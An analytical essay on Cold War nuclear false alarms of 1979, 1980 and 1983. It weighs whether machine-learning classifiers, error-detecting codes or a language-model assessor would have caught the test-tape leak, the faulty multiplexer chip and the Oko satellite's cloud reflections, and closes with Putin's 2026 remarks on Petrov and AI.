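The aim of a realistic test is to produce the same data as an attack. To the extent that the engineers succeed, the data contain nothing from which even a perfect classifier could tell the two apart. Bayes' theorem makes this precise. In its odds form, it says:

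odds of attack after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data in an attack ÷ probability of the data in a leaked test)

For a perfect imitation, the two probabilities in brackets are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay what they were before anyone looked at the data. If, as before, the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a realistic test leaks into the live system once in ten years, the odds are 0.001 to 0.1, or 1 to 100. An attack that looks perfectly convincing on the display therefore has about a 1% chance of being real.

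Evidence from a separate source can change these odds. Suppose a satellite with its own connection detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falsely reporting one during a leaked test. If it reports an attack, the odds rise by a factor of 9,900, to 99 to 1. If it reports nothing, they fall by a factor of about 100, to 1 to 10,000. This calculation assumes that the satellite's data cannot come from the same simulator as the test data. That was true of the direct feeds in November 1979 but not of the Australian station on 6 March.

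The confidence on the officer's screen would again depend on the mix of training data, not on these odds. A classifier trained on simulated attacks but no leaked tests might report 99% confidence in an attack. If engineers added leaked tests labelled "no attack", nearly identical inputs would carry opposite labels, and the reported confidence would follow the ratio of attacks to leaked tests that the engineers had chosen.

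### Keeping tests out of live warning

Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. He was right only about this kind of error. Two incidents with other causes followed in March 1980, less than four months later.

NORAD then got the separate computers it had previously been refused. GAO describes a $16 million test site in Colorado Springs with equipment that did the same job as the system inside Cheyenne Mountain. Programmers could now develop software there and overload it deliberately without touching the live system. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur. (Forden describes the site as a place to train operators, which fits the tape story better than GAO's account does.)

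Testing was never completely separated from the live warning system, because some exercises have to include the real radars and command posts. The Air Force set up a unit, now called the Test Control Flight, to keep test data separate from real data during these exercises. Smith reports that its 18 members oversee about 150 test and exercise configurations a year, with at least six people on each and all participants on a conference call. He also reports no incident since 1980 in any exercise the unit has overseen. This claim comes from the Air Force, but it covers several thousand configurations if 150 a year has been typical.

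All these measures control where data come from. Modern software can add a digital signature to each message, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver can then verify who signed the message and detect any change to it. Engineers could give real sensors and simulators separate sets of keys, and have the live warning computers accept only messages signed with a sensor's key. A simulated launch that arrived through a wrong connection would then fail the check, however realistic it looked. The signed part would also need a time and a serial number, because otherwise a replayed recording of genuine sensor data would pass.

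A test flag is a field that marks a message as simulated. If the signature covers the flag, no computer along the way can remove it unnoticed. But warning computers combine many detections into a track and many tracks into a missile count, so each program has to copy the flag into its own output. The PAVE PAWS computer failed at such a step when it took a simulated target for a real one. Programs should also keep real and simulated detections in separate tracks, since a test flag on a mixed track could hide a real missile.

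A signature proves only which device signed the data. If the Australian station had signed its simulated data with its live key, every computer would have accepted them as real. The sensor therefore has to sign its data before they reach any point where a simulator can be connected. Engineers also have to decide how to handle real data that fail the check, for example because a key has expired. Discarding them could hide an attack, so the safer choice is to display them as unverified and check them against another sensor.

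A system that uses a classifier has to check for the test flag before classifying a message. Software usually converts messages into a fixed set of measurements before a classifier reads them, and the flag can get lost in the conversion. Even if the flag is kept as an input, training determines how much weight the classifier gives it. If a separate program diverts test messages before classification, their handling doesn't depend on training.

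### Teaching a classifier to recognise exercises

A defender of machine learning could reply that small flaws in simulated data would help a classifier recognise it. For instance, the missiles in an exercise may all fly at their textbook speed, or the launches may follow a script to the second. A classifier trained on recordings of past exercises, all labelled "no attack", could learn these regularities and reject the next leaked test even if the data carried no signature.

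It might well succeed, but the exercise data also contain the plan of the attack. Planners write exercise scenarios from their best estimate of which bases the enemy would strike first, how many missiles it would fire and in what order. A classifier that learns to label such recordings "no attack" can learn the plan as easily as the flaws, since both are present in every example. The more accurate the planners' estimate, the more a real attack would resemble the exercise, and the more likely the classifier would be to dismiss it.

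Training the classifier on the same plans labeled both as exercises and as attacks would not solve this, because the attack examples are simulated too. If they come from the same simulator as the exercises, they have the same flaws. If they come from a different one, the classifier may learn to tell the simulators apart, and nobody knows which simulator's data a real attack would resemble more.

A narrower version of the idea is more promising. Engineers have recordings of real missile tests and can simulate each launch. A program trained on these pairs would only classify tracks as coming from a sensor or a simulator, and would not need an attack plan. It could have flagged the tracks of 9 November if the simulation was crude enough. But it would become less useful as simulators improved, and the engineers who run warning tests have good reason to improve them.

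The program's errors would also be hard to measure for a large attack, the case that matters most. Hundreds of simultaneous launches could overload processors, delay messages and leave gaps in tracks, which recordings of single test launches would not show. A program trained on normal sensor data might mistake these effects for signs of a simulation. Its output should therefore prompt an officer to check the direct sensor feeds, and should never by itself lower the reported probability of an attack.

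## The failed chip of 1980

In three false alarms between 28 May and 6 June 1980, missiles appeared on the screens of other command posts while NORAD's own screens showed none. Test data played no part in these alarms, so the test site that NORAD obtained after November 1979 could not have prevented them. Harold Brown described all three to President Carter in a memorandum of 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

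### Three alarms in ten days

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at the alternate command center in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. The numbers vanished so quickly that nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began to look for the cause.

The alarm of 3 June lasted about half an hour. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC officers called NORAD and learned that it had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty officer still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, less than two minutes after the first display. Brown explained in *False Missile Alerts*, another memorandum to Carter, that SAC no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, so it had to ready the ones on the ground at any indication of missiles, however unlikely.

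SAC's screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft. Six minutes after the first display, the screen showed 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 ICBMs, all marked as having hit their targets. These had apparently landed within minutes of appearing, far sooner than an ICBM can arrive.

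Budura's NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), puts the start of the missile display conference at minute 14 and the last false numbers at minute 18. But at minute 24 the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the conference to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. However, a conference at this level triggered its own protective steps, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended after 32 minutes, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

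By then NORAD had repeatedly denied that an attack was under way. After the first call, its officers reported that no satellite or radar had detected a launch, and then that all systems were clear. They assessed the data as false during the display conference, and their commander confirmed during the threat assessment conference that there was no threat. The other posts still gave weight to their displays, which is a human problem more than a technical one.

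*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) gives a duration of only 3 minutes and 12 seconds. Brown and Budura both wrote within weeks of the event and agree on 32 minutes, so Borning's figure is probably wrong, unless it covers only the time until SAC's screen first cleared.

On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD had been running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, but the computers were still connected to the other command posts, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the data. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

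GAO was probably mistaken in listing a threat assessment conference on that day. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), an internal White House note from the same afternoon, puts the response below that level.

| Date and time | SAC | Pentagon | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | None | 9,000 |
| 3 June, start | 2, then 200 | None | None |
| 3 June, minute 6 | 2,020 | None | None |
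| 3 June, from minute 12 | Not recorded | 200, then 220 | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

### A line check in the form of an attack message

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles, so a routine check differed from a report of two missiles by one digit.

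The failed chip was in a multiplexer, the minicomputer that composed these messages and sent them over the lines. The 2s that the chip wrote over the zeros appeared at random, in different fields and at different command posts, so the posts received contradictory numbers. NORAD's crew could not see the false messages because their own screens received data by another route.

The chip was a 74175, a common 46-cent part that stores four bits. It is unclear why it failed. Several laboratories concluded that tarnish on its pins was not the cause. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown's report to Carter in August, says that investigators were almost certain this chip was responsible but still did not know what had happened inside it. The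 system contained 552 circuit boards of generally similar design, built to commercial rather than military quality.

Inserted 2s also don't explain every number. They can turn zeros into 2, 200, 220, 2,000 or 2,020, but not into 6 or 9,000. Borning writes that the multiplexer inserted random digits, whereas Brown and the senators mention only 2s. Perhaps a display added up several fields, so that three 2s made 6. Reaching 9,000 this way would take at least five four-digit fields, and none of the official accounts mentions such a sum.

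In August, Brown named two causes besides the chip. The programs lacked adequate error detection, and NORAD could not monitor what it was sending. He thought fixing any one of the three before 3 June would have prevented or shortened the alarms.

### The replay by position

Besides the three hypothetical systems, the table again includes a classifier at SAC that receives only the messages from NORAD.

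| System | What it would have read | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sensor detector | Real data without launches | Missed |
| Fusion classifier inside NORAD | Real data without launches | Missed |
| Classifier on messages arriving at SAC | False counts | Probably confirmed with 1980 training, uncertain with today's |
| Language-model assessor at SAC | False counts and empty sensor displays | Probably rejected |

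The evidence for the two misses is stronger than the evidence for most of the verdicts on the November alarm. Brown told Carter that the sensors never registered an attack and that NORAD's main computer never indicated one. A fusion classifier in that computer would have received the same data and correctly output "no attack". That output would then have passed through the faulty multiplexer, which could have changed a probability of attack of 0.000, for example, to 0.200 before it reached SAC.

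The classifier would have added little at NORAD, because its officers could already see that the sensors had detected nothing. SAC's officers needed to know that their own screen was wrong, but a classifier at NORAD had no access to that screen.

A classifier at SAC would have had access to the false numbers. According to Hart and Goldwater, American radars would probably detect a Soviet attack's submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch and its ICBMs, through BMEWS, several minutes later. On 3 June, SAC's screen showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and at minute 6 it showed 2,020 ICBMs from BMEWS. A classifier trained on simulated attacks could easily have labeled this sequence a growing raid.

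There were also signs of a fault. The 200 missiles disappeared before the ICBMs appeared, and missiles in flight don't disappear all at once. Every count at SAC consisted only of 0s and 2s, which is true of just 15 of the numbers from 1 to 9,999. But software normally passes a count to a classifier as a quantity, so the classifier would treat 2,020 as almost the same as 2,019 and lose the pattern in the digits.

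The classifier's choice between the two readings would probably have depended on its training. The 3,703 routine display conferences of 1979 and the first half of 1980 all came from real sensor detections or from changes to the sensors. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment also sent false information, perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980. A classifier built before the alarms would therefore have had no corrupted messages to learn from. Every message in its training data that showed hundreds of threatening missiles would have come from a simulated attack, so it would probably have confirmed this one as an attack.

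NORAD's estimate also allows a rough calculation of how likely an unsupported missile count is to be real. Suppose one in ten of these equipment errors put missiles on a screen, or about one every four years, and the chance of an attack is again 1 in 1,000 per year. A missile count is then 250 times as likely to come from a fault as from an attack, before anyone checks the other evidence.

Engineers today could fill the gap in the training data by altering random bits in recorded messages. This is much easier than simulating an attack, but they would have to label the messages carefully. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data. A real attack could also produce erratic counts by damaging lines and computers. If engineers labelled all erratic messages "no attack", the classifier might dismiss warnings of an attack that was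 damaging the lines. A better label would be "faulty link", which leaves the question of an attack to other evidence.

A simple program without machine learning could have compared the screens at the posts. When the system works properly, every post receives the same data from NORAD. Once SAC's screens showed 200 missiles and the Pentagon's showed none, at least one of the two messages had to be wrong.

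The language-model assessor would have read SAC's direct displays from the satellites and PAVE PAWS, which showed no launches and so contradicted the report of 200 submarine-launched missiles. SAC had no direct data from BMEWS to check the report of 2,020 ICBMs, but the satellites should have detected those launches several minutes before the radars. The assessor would have had enough information to reject the alarm, but only an experiment could show whether it would have used that information.

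Speed could have been a disadvantage on 28 May. The false numbers disappeared after six seconds, before the officers had taken any action. Software that met the Defense Innovation Unit's five-second limit for alerts could have reported 2,020 missiles while the numbers were still on the screen.

### How an error check would have worked

An error-detecting code is a more direct remedy than a classifier. The sender computes a few extra bits from the message and attaches them. The receiver repeats the computation on the message that arrives, and if the result differs from the attached bits, the data changed on the way.

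The simplest code is a parity bit. With even parity, the sender adds a 0 or a 1 to each character so that the total number of 1s is even. Suppose NORAD had sent its digits in ASCII, a standard code that represents each character by seven bits. The digit "0" has two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. The table shows what happens if a fault changes the digit but not the parity bit.

| Digit received | ASCII code | Bits that differ from "0" | Number of 1s | Result of the parity check |
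|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0110000 | 0 | 2 | Passes correctly |
| 2 | 0110010 | 1 | 3 | Detects the error |
| 6 | 0110110 | 2 | 4 | Misses the error |
| 9 | 0111001 | 2 | 4 | Misses the error |

A parity check would have detected each inserted 2. It would have missed the 6 at the Pentagon and the 9 in Maryland if a fault had changed those digits directly, because changing two bits leaves the parity the same.

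A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) can detect such changes. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by an agreed divisor and attaches the remainder. The division uses arithmetic without carrying, in which subtracting means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. In this arithmetic, an error's effect on the remainder depends only on which bits changed.

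The divisor 1011, for example, leaves a three-bit remainder. Changing "0" to "6" alters the bits in the pattern 110, which is shorter than the divisor, so the remainder is 110. Changing "0" to "9" alters them in the pattern 1001, and subtracting 1011 leaves 010. Neither remainder is zero, so the receiver detects both errors. Digits after the changed one would alter these remainders but could never make them zero.

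When a message contains several errors, a short remainder can still match by chance. A 3-bit remainder would miss about one in eight random corruptions, and a 16-bit remainder about one in 65,000. Lengthening the remainder doesn't make the system miss more attacks, because a genuine attack message that arrives undamaged always passes, whereas a stricter threshold on a classifier would.

However, an error check has to cover the whole route. Brown reported in August that NORAD's system had removed and restored simple error checks as messages passed through its parts. A device that works this way verifies the parity bit, strips it off, processes the bare digit and computes a new parity bit. If a chip changes a 0 to a 2 during processing, the new bit matches the 2, and every later check passes. According to Borning, the line checks had no standard error detection at all.

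By August, the simple checks stayed with each message all the way to the receiving command posts. Brown still thought the same failure would very probably put false missiles on their screens again, because the chip produced bursts of errors. He wanted a CRC before the main computer resumed its full duties, even if that meant another three months on the backup. Hart and Goldwater listed the work as complete in October.

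A CRC shows only that a message arrived as the sender composed it. It would not have stopped the test data of November 1979, because the computers would have generated correct check bits for the simulated attack.

NORAD also changed the line check to report the state of the line without any fields for missile counts, so a few wrong digits could no longer turn it into an attack message. An alarm would sound at NORAD if a message with missile counts went out. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

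### The software fix that failed

NORAD had already tried a quicker repair after the alarm of 3 June, installing what Budura calls a "software trap", meant to detect the error if it recurred and block the false data. On 6 June the false data went out anyway. Brown told Carter that the trap had not immediately identified the error. The White House note, however, describes the information as almost identical to that of 3 June.

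Brown didn't explain why the trap failed. It may have contained a programming mistake, but a rule based on the first alarm could also easily have missed the second. On 3 June, the false data began with 2 submarine-launched missiles at SAC and took 12 minutes to reach the Pentagon. On 6 June, they began with 2,000 ICBMs and reached the other posts within seconds. A rule that looked for a jump from 2 to 200, or for submarine-launched missiles at SAC alone, would have matched the first alarm but not the second.

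One example cannot show which of its features come from the fault and which are chance. This is true for both hand-written rules and learned classifiers, but a classifier with millions of weights can pick up many more chance features. The alarm of 28 May was a second example, but a rule based on both might still have gone wrong. The number 2,020 had appeared on both dates and would have been an obvious thing to look for. It appeared again on 6 June, but in Maryland, a few seconds after SAC's screen had shown 2,000.

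One of NORAD's later repairs was to add programs that followed each message through its preparation and checked that the outgoing version matched what had gone in. Any difference is an error, whether a chip has inserted 2s, 9s or something nobody has seen before, so the programs need no examples of past faults. They must check the message after it leaves the multiplexer, because they would miss any fault that occurs after the check.

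## Sunlight on clouds in September 1983

Unlike the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began at the sensor. A satellite detected real infrared light, and a program classified it as rocket exhaust. A single-sensor machine-learning detector would have replaced that program, so it could have changed the outcome in this case.

The warning system, Oko, had formally entered service only in December 1982, after development that began in the early 1970s (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Podvig writes that seven satellites were working by September 1983, but Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, counted nine. Shortly after midnight, the computer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to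 "missile attack". The alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff.

### A view along the edge of the earth

Each Oko satellite circled the earth every 12 hours on a long, narrow orbit with a low point of 1,200 km. A satellite moves slowly near the top of such an orbit, so it can watch the same region for hours. Once a day, each one reached its highest point over northern Europe, where it viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Forden and colleagues put the height of that point at roughly 32,000 km. By Kepler's third law, a 12-hour orbit with a low point of 1,200 km must reach about 39,000 km, so one of their figures must be wrong. The error doesn't affect the explanation of the alarm.

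The designers also seem to have limited the detector to a narrow band of infrared light. Forden and colleagues believe the band was at either 2.7 micrometres, where hot water vapour and carbon dioxide both radiate strongly, or 4.3 micrometres, where carbon dioxide does. Rocket exhaust consists mainly of these two gases. The atmosphere contains them too, but it is cold, so in these bands it absorbs far more light than it emits. Most reflected sunlight therefore never reaches space, and the earth looks dark.

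The grazing view strengthened this effect because light that leaves the earth at a shallow angle crosses much more air. A ray at 5° to the horizontal passes through about ten times as much air as a vertical one. Suppose the atmosphere lets through half the light on a vertical path. At 5°, only 0.5¹⁰ of the light, or about a thousandth, would get through. Sunlight that reflects off the ground at this angle crosses the air twice, so only about a millionth would remain.

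The air hides a missile's exhaust in the same way until the missile reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 km, for a sensor working at 2.7 micrometres, or 30 to 40 km, for one working at 4.3 micrometres.

### How clouds could act as mirrors

On the night of the alarm, the satellite assigned to watch the United States was Cosmos 1382, which was just reaching the top of its orbit. Northern Europe, below it, was dark, while the American missile fields were in daylight. Around the equinox the sun is almost directly above the equator, so the line between day and night runs close to both poles. According to Forden and colleagues, a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, would have pointed at the sun at the moment of the alarm.

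A rough surface such as a cloud normally scatters sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one observer. A mirror reflects light at the same angle at which it arrived. At a grazing angle, this hardly changes the light's direction. A ray that meets a level surface at 5°, for example, turns by only 10°. For such a reflection to reach a satellite, the sun, the cloud and the satellite must lie nearly in line, as they did that night.

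Seen from the right direction, a perfect mirror reflecting the sun is as bright as the sun, or about 46,000 times as bright as a perfectly white surface under an overhead sun. Clouds are poor mirrors, but high clouds contain ice crystals, and flat crystals that float level can reflect some light as a mirror does. If a cloud reflected only a thousandth of the sunlight this way, it would still look nearly 50 times as bright as the white surface.

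The atmosphere also absorbs much less of the sunlight reflected off high clouds, because about three quarters of the air and nearly all the water vapour lie below an altitude of 10 km. In the illustration above, sunlight reflected off a cloud at this height would keep about 3% of its strength instead of a millionth. The designers had chosen the grazing view to suppress reflected sunlight, but it made a mirror-like reflection possible.

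The sun's direction shifted by a quarter of a degree each minute, so the conditions for a reflection would have moved from one cloud to the next. This fits the reports of one launch and then others.

### How well the explanation is supported

Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess. They worked out the positions of the sun and the satellite from orbital mechanics, but inferred the high clouds over Montana from the alarm itself. Two later pieces of evidence support the explanation. In 1984, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different position as a backup, which would make sense if reflections were the problem. A Soviet general also wrote, in a memoir cited by Podvig, that an official commission found the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

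The commission's reported finding also fits sunlight entering the telescope directly, rather than reflecting off clouds, because the sun was almost in the satellite's line of sight. Several clouds would explain the separate reports better than stray light in one telescope would, but the public evidence doesn't rule out stray light. The cause matters for the replay because training a detector on recordings of cloud reflections might not help it with stray light.

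Operators checked the software's alarm against the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no launch. The crew also tested the equipment and programs and found no malfunction. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, then reported the alarm as false, partly because there was no visual confirmation and the system had reported only a few missiles.

The weight the visual check deserved depends on how often the operators would have seen a real launch in that light. If they would have seen nine out of ten launches, not seeing one cuts the odds of a launch rather than a false alarm to a tenth. If glare would have hidden half of all launches, it only halves those odds. The picture also came from the same satellite as the alarm, so the check could expose a software error but was open to the same glare.

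### Telling a reflection from a launch

A missile and a reflection can look alike in a single image. Over several sweeps, they should differ in how they move, how their brightness changes and how long they last.

The American satellites relied on movement to detect missiles. Forden and colleagues explain that ground computers compared the brightness of each square, about 1 km wide, with its brightness ten seconds before and after. A missile travelling at 1 km per second crosses about ten squares in ten seconds. A cloud in a strong wind of 50 metres per second drifts half a kilometre and usually stays in the same square. But the reflection can jump from cloud to cloud, and a program that joined the flashes into a track might calculate a speed for an object that did not exist.

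In a grazing view, height is probably the most useful part of the source's movement, because a missile keeps rising away from the edge of the earth while a reflection stays at the height of its cloud. If Oko used the 2.7-micrometre band, a missile would have first appeared at 10 to 15 km, about as high as the highest clouds over Montana, so the two would have been hardest to tell apart in the first seconds. In the 4.3-micrometre band, a missile would have appeared well above any cloud. Either way, a program that could measure height to within a few kilometres would have needed perhaps a minute to determine whether the source was climbing.

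A missile's brightness increases as it climbs out of the air that absorbs its light, dips between rocket stages, and drops sharply when the last engine stops. Sunlight reflected off a cloud doesn't follow this sequence. It brightens and fades as the angles change or the cloud breaks up, but it could still resemble part of a launch if the satellite observed it only briefly.

If a long-range missile's engines burn for three minutes, a source that shines for ten minutes cannot be a missile. But this test takes longer than the burn itself, and it cannot rule out reflections that fade sooner. The atmosphere hides the first minute of a three-minute burn, so a satellite has about two minutes of data. That is 12 sweeps for the American satellites, or 30 to 40 for the Russian ones if Forden and colleagues' estimate of three to four seconds per sweep is right.

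Better sensors could provide other ways to tell sunlight from missile exhaust. Sunlight is strong in neighbouring infrared bands where exhaust is weak, so a detector could compare two bands. Forden and colleagues also suggest polarising filters, which would reduce reflected light as polarised sunglasses reduce glare from the sea. They were surprised that nobody had tried them in a warning satellite. A planned American and Russian research project could have tested the filters, but the United States cancelled it in 1999. They would help less with a view like Oko's, because light reflected at a very shallow angle is only weakly polarised.

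### Learned detectors before and after 1983

A learned detector could use all these features, but only if its training examples made them useful. By September 1983, Oko had been in service for only one earlier equinox, that March. Its developers may have had recordings from the years of testing, but probably few or none showed a bright reflection in exactly this geometry. Nearly all their harmless examples would have shown weak, scattered sunlight.

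Brightness alone would separate such examples from launches almost perfectly, so training would give it a large weight. Suppose that ordinary reflections have a brightness of about 1 on some scale and rocket exhausts about 10. The detector gives even odds at a brightness of 5, and each further unit triples the odds of a launch. A missile at 10 then gets odds of 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, which the detector reports as a confidence of 99.6%. A reflection at 15 gets 3¹⁰ to 1, about 59,000 to 1, and a confidence of 99.998%. The reflection scores higher than a real missile because it lies further from the harmless examples, and nothing in the training penalises a source for being too bright. (A novelty detector might flag it, if the designers had added one.)

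A detector from 1983 would therefore probably have confirmed the alarm. Its designer could have made this less likely by including the change in position between sweeps as an input. But if brightness already separated the training examples, training would have done little to make the detector rely on movement.

Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that processing the raw data on the ground had given Russia more than 15 years of detailed records of natural infrared sources. A detector trained today on the reflections in those records would have examples of bright sources that do not climb, so it might reject the 1983 alarm even though the replay excludes that night from its training data.

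Only performance figures specific to sunlight reflected off clouds can settle whether a learned detector would have prevented the 1983 false alarm. The Northrop Grumman filter could have removed 80% of false tracks in its trial, but that figure covers false tracks of all kinds. If one in a thousand was a mirror-like reflection from a cloud, the filter could have let them all through and its score would have changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

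Testing a detector on reflections alone is difficult because all the flashes from one evening share the same sun angle and often the same bank of cloud, so they amount to about one example. If engineers split an evening's flashes between the training and test sets, they would be testing the detector on examples very similar to those it was trained on. They need to keep all the flashes from an evening in the same set. To show with 95% confidence that the detector gives a false confirmation on no more than one evening in ten, they would need about 30 separate evenings without an error. If the right combination of sun, satellite and high cloud occurred four times a year, this would take more than seven years.

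Reflections of this kind occur at particular times of year and at particular sun angles, so a detector that receives the date and the sun's position could learn from the labels to answer "no launch" whenever conditions are right for a reflection. It would then miss a missile launched at that moment. Test launches during those periods would be the best remedy, but the United States does not test missiles from its operational silos in Montana. Russian engineers would therefore have to insert simulated exhaust into real recordings of reflections, which brings back the problem of small differences between simulated and real data.

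A program without machine learning could do part of this job. The positions of the sun and the satellites are known years ahead, so engineers can calculate where a level cloud would reflect sunlight into the detector at any moment. The program could mark every detection in that area as doubtful and have another sensor check it, without lowering the chance of detecting a missile elsewhere.

### The verdicts

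In 1983, the fusion classifier would have received data from Oko and the radars around the Soviet border. The last row of the table is an exception to the replay's rules, included to show what another satellite would have added.

| System | Trained on data from before the alarm | Trained on all data up to today, except the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sensor detector | Probably confirmed | Possibly rejected |
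| Fusion classifier with the sensors of 1983 | Probably confirmed at first, rejected once radars should have detected missiles | Possibly rejected at once, otherwise when the radars should have detected missiles |
| Language-model assessor | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Fusion classifier with a second satellite in another position | Probably rejected | Probably rejected |

The radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM, which flies for about 30, so a fusion classifier would have depended on the satellite alone for roughly the first 15 minutes.

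The language-model assessor would have received conflicting evidence: a computer report of several launches, an equipment test that found no fault, and a visual check that found no missile. It could also have received background reports that the system was new and had raised false alarms before. Podvig describes the overall reliability of Soviet early warning as "rather low" and thinks its operators understood this. Experiments would be needed to show whether a language model would give such background enough weight against a formal attack warning.

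These verdicts are based on weaker evidence than the American ones. Podvig notes that there are virtually no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### Five reports from one cause

The computer at the command centre eventually reported five launches. Soviet warnings distinguished between a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch, so additional reports raised the level of the alarm. Raising the level was reasonable because five missiles are more dangerous than one, but the additional reports did not prove that the first was right.

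Suppose that one report is 20 times as likely if there is a launch as if there is none. It then favours "launch" by 20 to 1. If five reports were independent, their factors would multiply:

20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 3,200,000

When reports may share a cause, each factor has to take the earlier reports into account. The second factor is the probability of a second report, given the first, if there is an attack, divided by the same probability if there is no attack. Once sunlight has reflected off one cloud into the detector, it is likely to reflect off nearby clouds too. If each later report is as likely under these conditions as in an attack, its factor is 1, and five reports favour "launch" by 20 to 1, the same as one report.

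The truth may lie in between, because further reflections are likely but not certain. The next table treats the whole episode as one event and combines the reports with the earlier example's base rate of 5 attacks in 10 million events, or odds of 1 to 2 million.

| Factor for each report after the first | Combined factor for five reports | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully shared cause) | 20 | 1 in 100,000 |
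| 1.2 | 41 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 2 | 320 | 1 in 6,250 |
| 20 (independent) | 3,200,000 | 62% |

Treating the same five reports as independent turns a remote possibility of attack into a probable one. Even the moderate error of using a factor of 2 instead of 1 for each report after the first makes the estimated odds of an attack 16 times too high.

Classifiers can make this mistake even if nobody programmed it in. The single-sensor detector classifies each track separately, so the computer behind it receives five high-confidence results and no information about their shared cause. A fusion classifier processes all the tracks together and could learn the connection, but only if its training data contained it. If a simulator scatters false detections at random, five within a few minutes almost never occur in the harmless examples, so the classifier learns that a cluster means an attack. Engineers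 would need to simulate the sun and clouds, so that one cause produces many false detections at once, or train on recordings of whole evenings.

### A second viewing angle

A second satellite in a different position adds much more evidence than further reports from the first, because hot exhaust radiates in every direction while a mirror-like reflection goes in only one. A satellite far enough outside the reflection's path would have seen real missiles but not the reflected sunlight.

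According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began in 1984 to dedicate a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to providing a second view of the American missile fields. The satellite was in geostationary orbit, so it stayed above the same point on the equator. Its view was very different from that of the Oko satellite on duty, and at least one of the two views was free of reflections at any moment. The Soviet Union had also reserved a position on the other side of the United States. With satellites in both positions, one could still observe the missile fields near sunrise or sunset, when the sun was almost behind them in the other's view.

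To estimate the gain from a second satellite, suppose that each satellite detects 99% of launches and reports a launch in 5% of harmless events like this one, and that their errors are independent. A report from the first satellite then favours "launch" by about 20 to 1. If the second also reports a launch, the combined factor is about 400 to 1. If the second reports nothing, its factor is 0.01 ÷ 0.95, or about 1 to 95, and the combined evidence is nearly 5 to 1 *against* a launch. A simple fusion classifier with both views could also do well without any recorded reflections in its training data, because it would only have to learn that launches appear in both views.

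The second satellite provides only partly independent confirmation, because it also detects infrared light. It protects against false alarms from reflected sunlight, but a large fire or a harmless rocket could appear in both views.

### Putin's claim about algorithms

On 1 October 2026, Vladimir Putin used Petrov's case to warn against military AI in a speech to the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum. Взгляд's *Путин рассказал, как советский ракетчик предотвратил начало ядерной войны в 1983 году*, a news item that draws on the president's website, quotes him as saying that any algorithm would have classified the signal as unambiguous grounds for an "ответно-встречный удар" (a retaliatory strike launched on warning, before the attacker's warheads arrive). He added that things could have gone quite differently with artificial intelligence in Petrov's place.

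State media made the claim stronger. Мамров (2026), in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, paraphrased Putin as saying that no artificial intelligence could have found the error. Life.ru's *Человек против алгоритма* reports his broader argument that people are slower than machines but have an intuition that can lead them to the right decision when it isn't obvious.

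The claim is partly right about classifying the signal. An algorithm did classify it as an attack in 1983, and a learned detector with the data of the time would probably have done the same. But "any algorithm" is too broad. A program that checked whether the source was climbing might have rejected the alarm, and one that compared two viewing angles probably would have. According to Forden and colleagues, Soviet engineers later changed the system's hardware and software to filter out such reflections, so the engineers evidently thought an algorithm could deal with them.

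The claim is weaker still as a statement about a strike. Petrov's centre judged whether satellite warnings were valid and reported to the next command post. It did not decide on retaliation, and a machine in his place would have sent a wrong report up the chain. Podvig sets out what had to happen before a launch:

1. The General Staff's command centre received and validated the alarm.
2. Its duty officer set up a conference call, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
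3. If they agreed, they sent a *preliminary command*, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. In peacetime, the system could not carry one out.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then issue a launch order, or decide not to.

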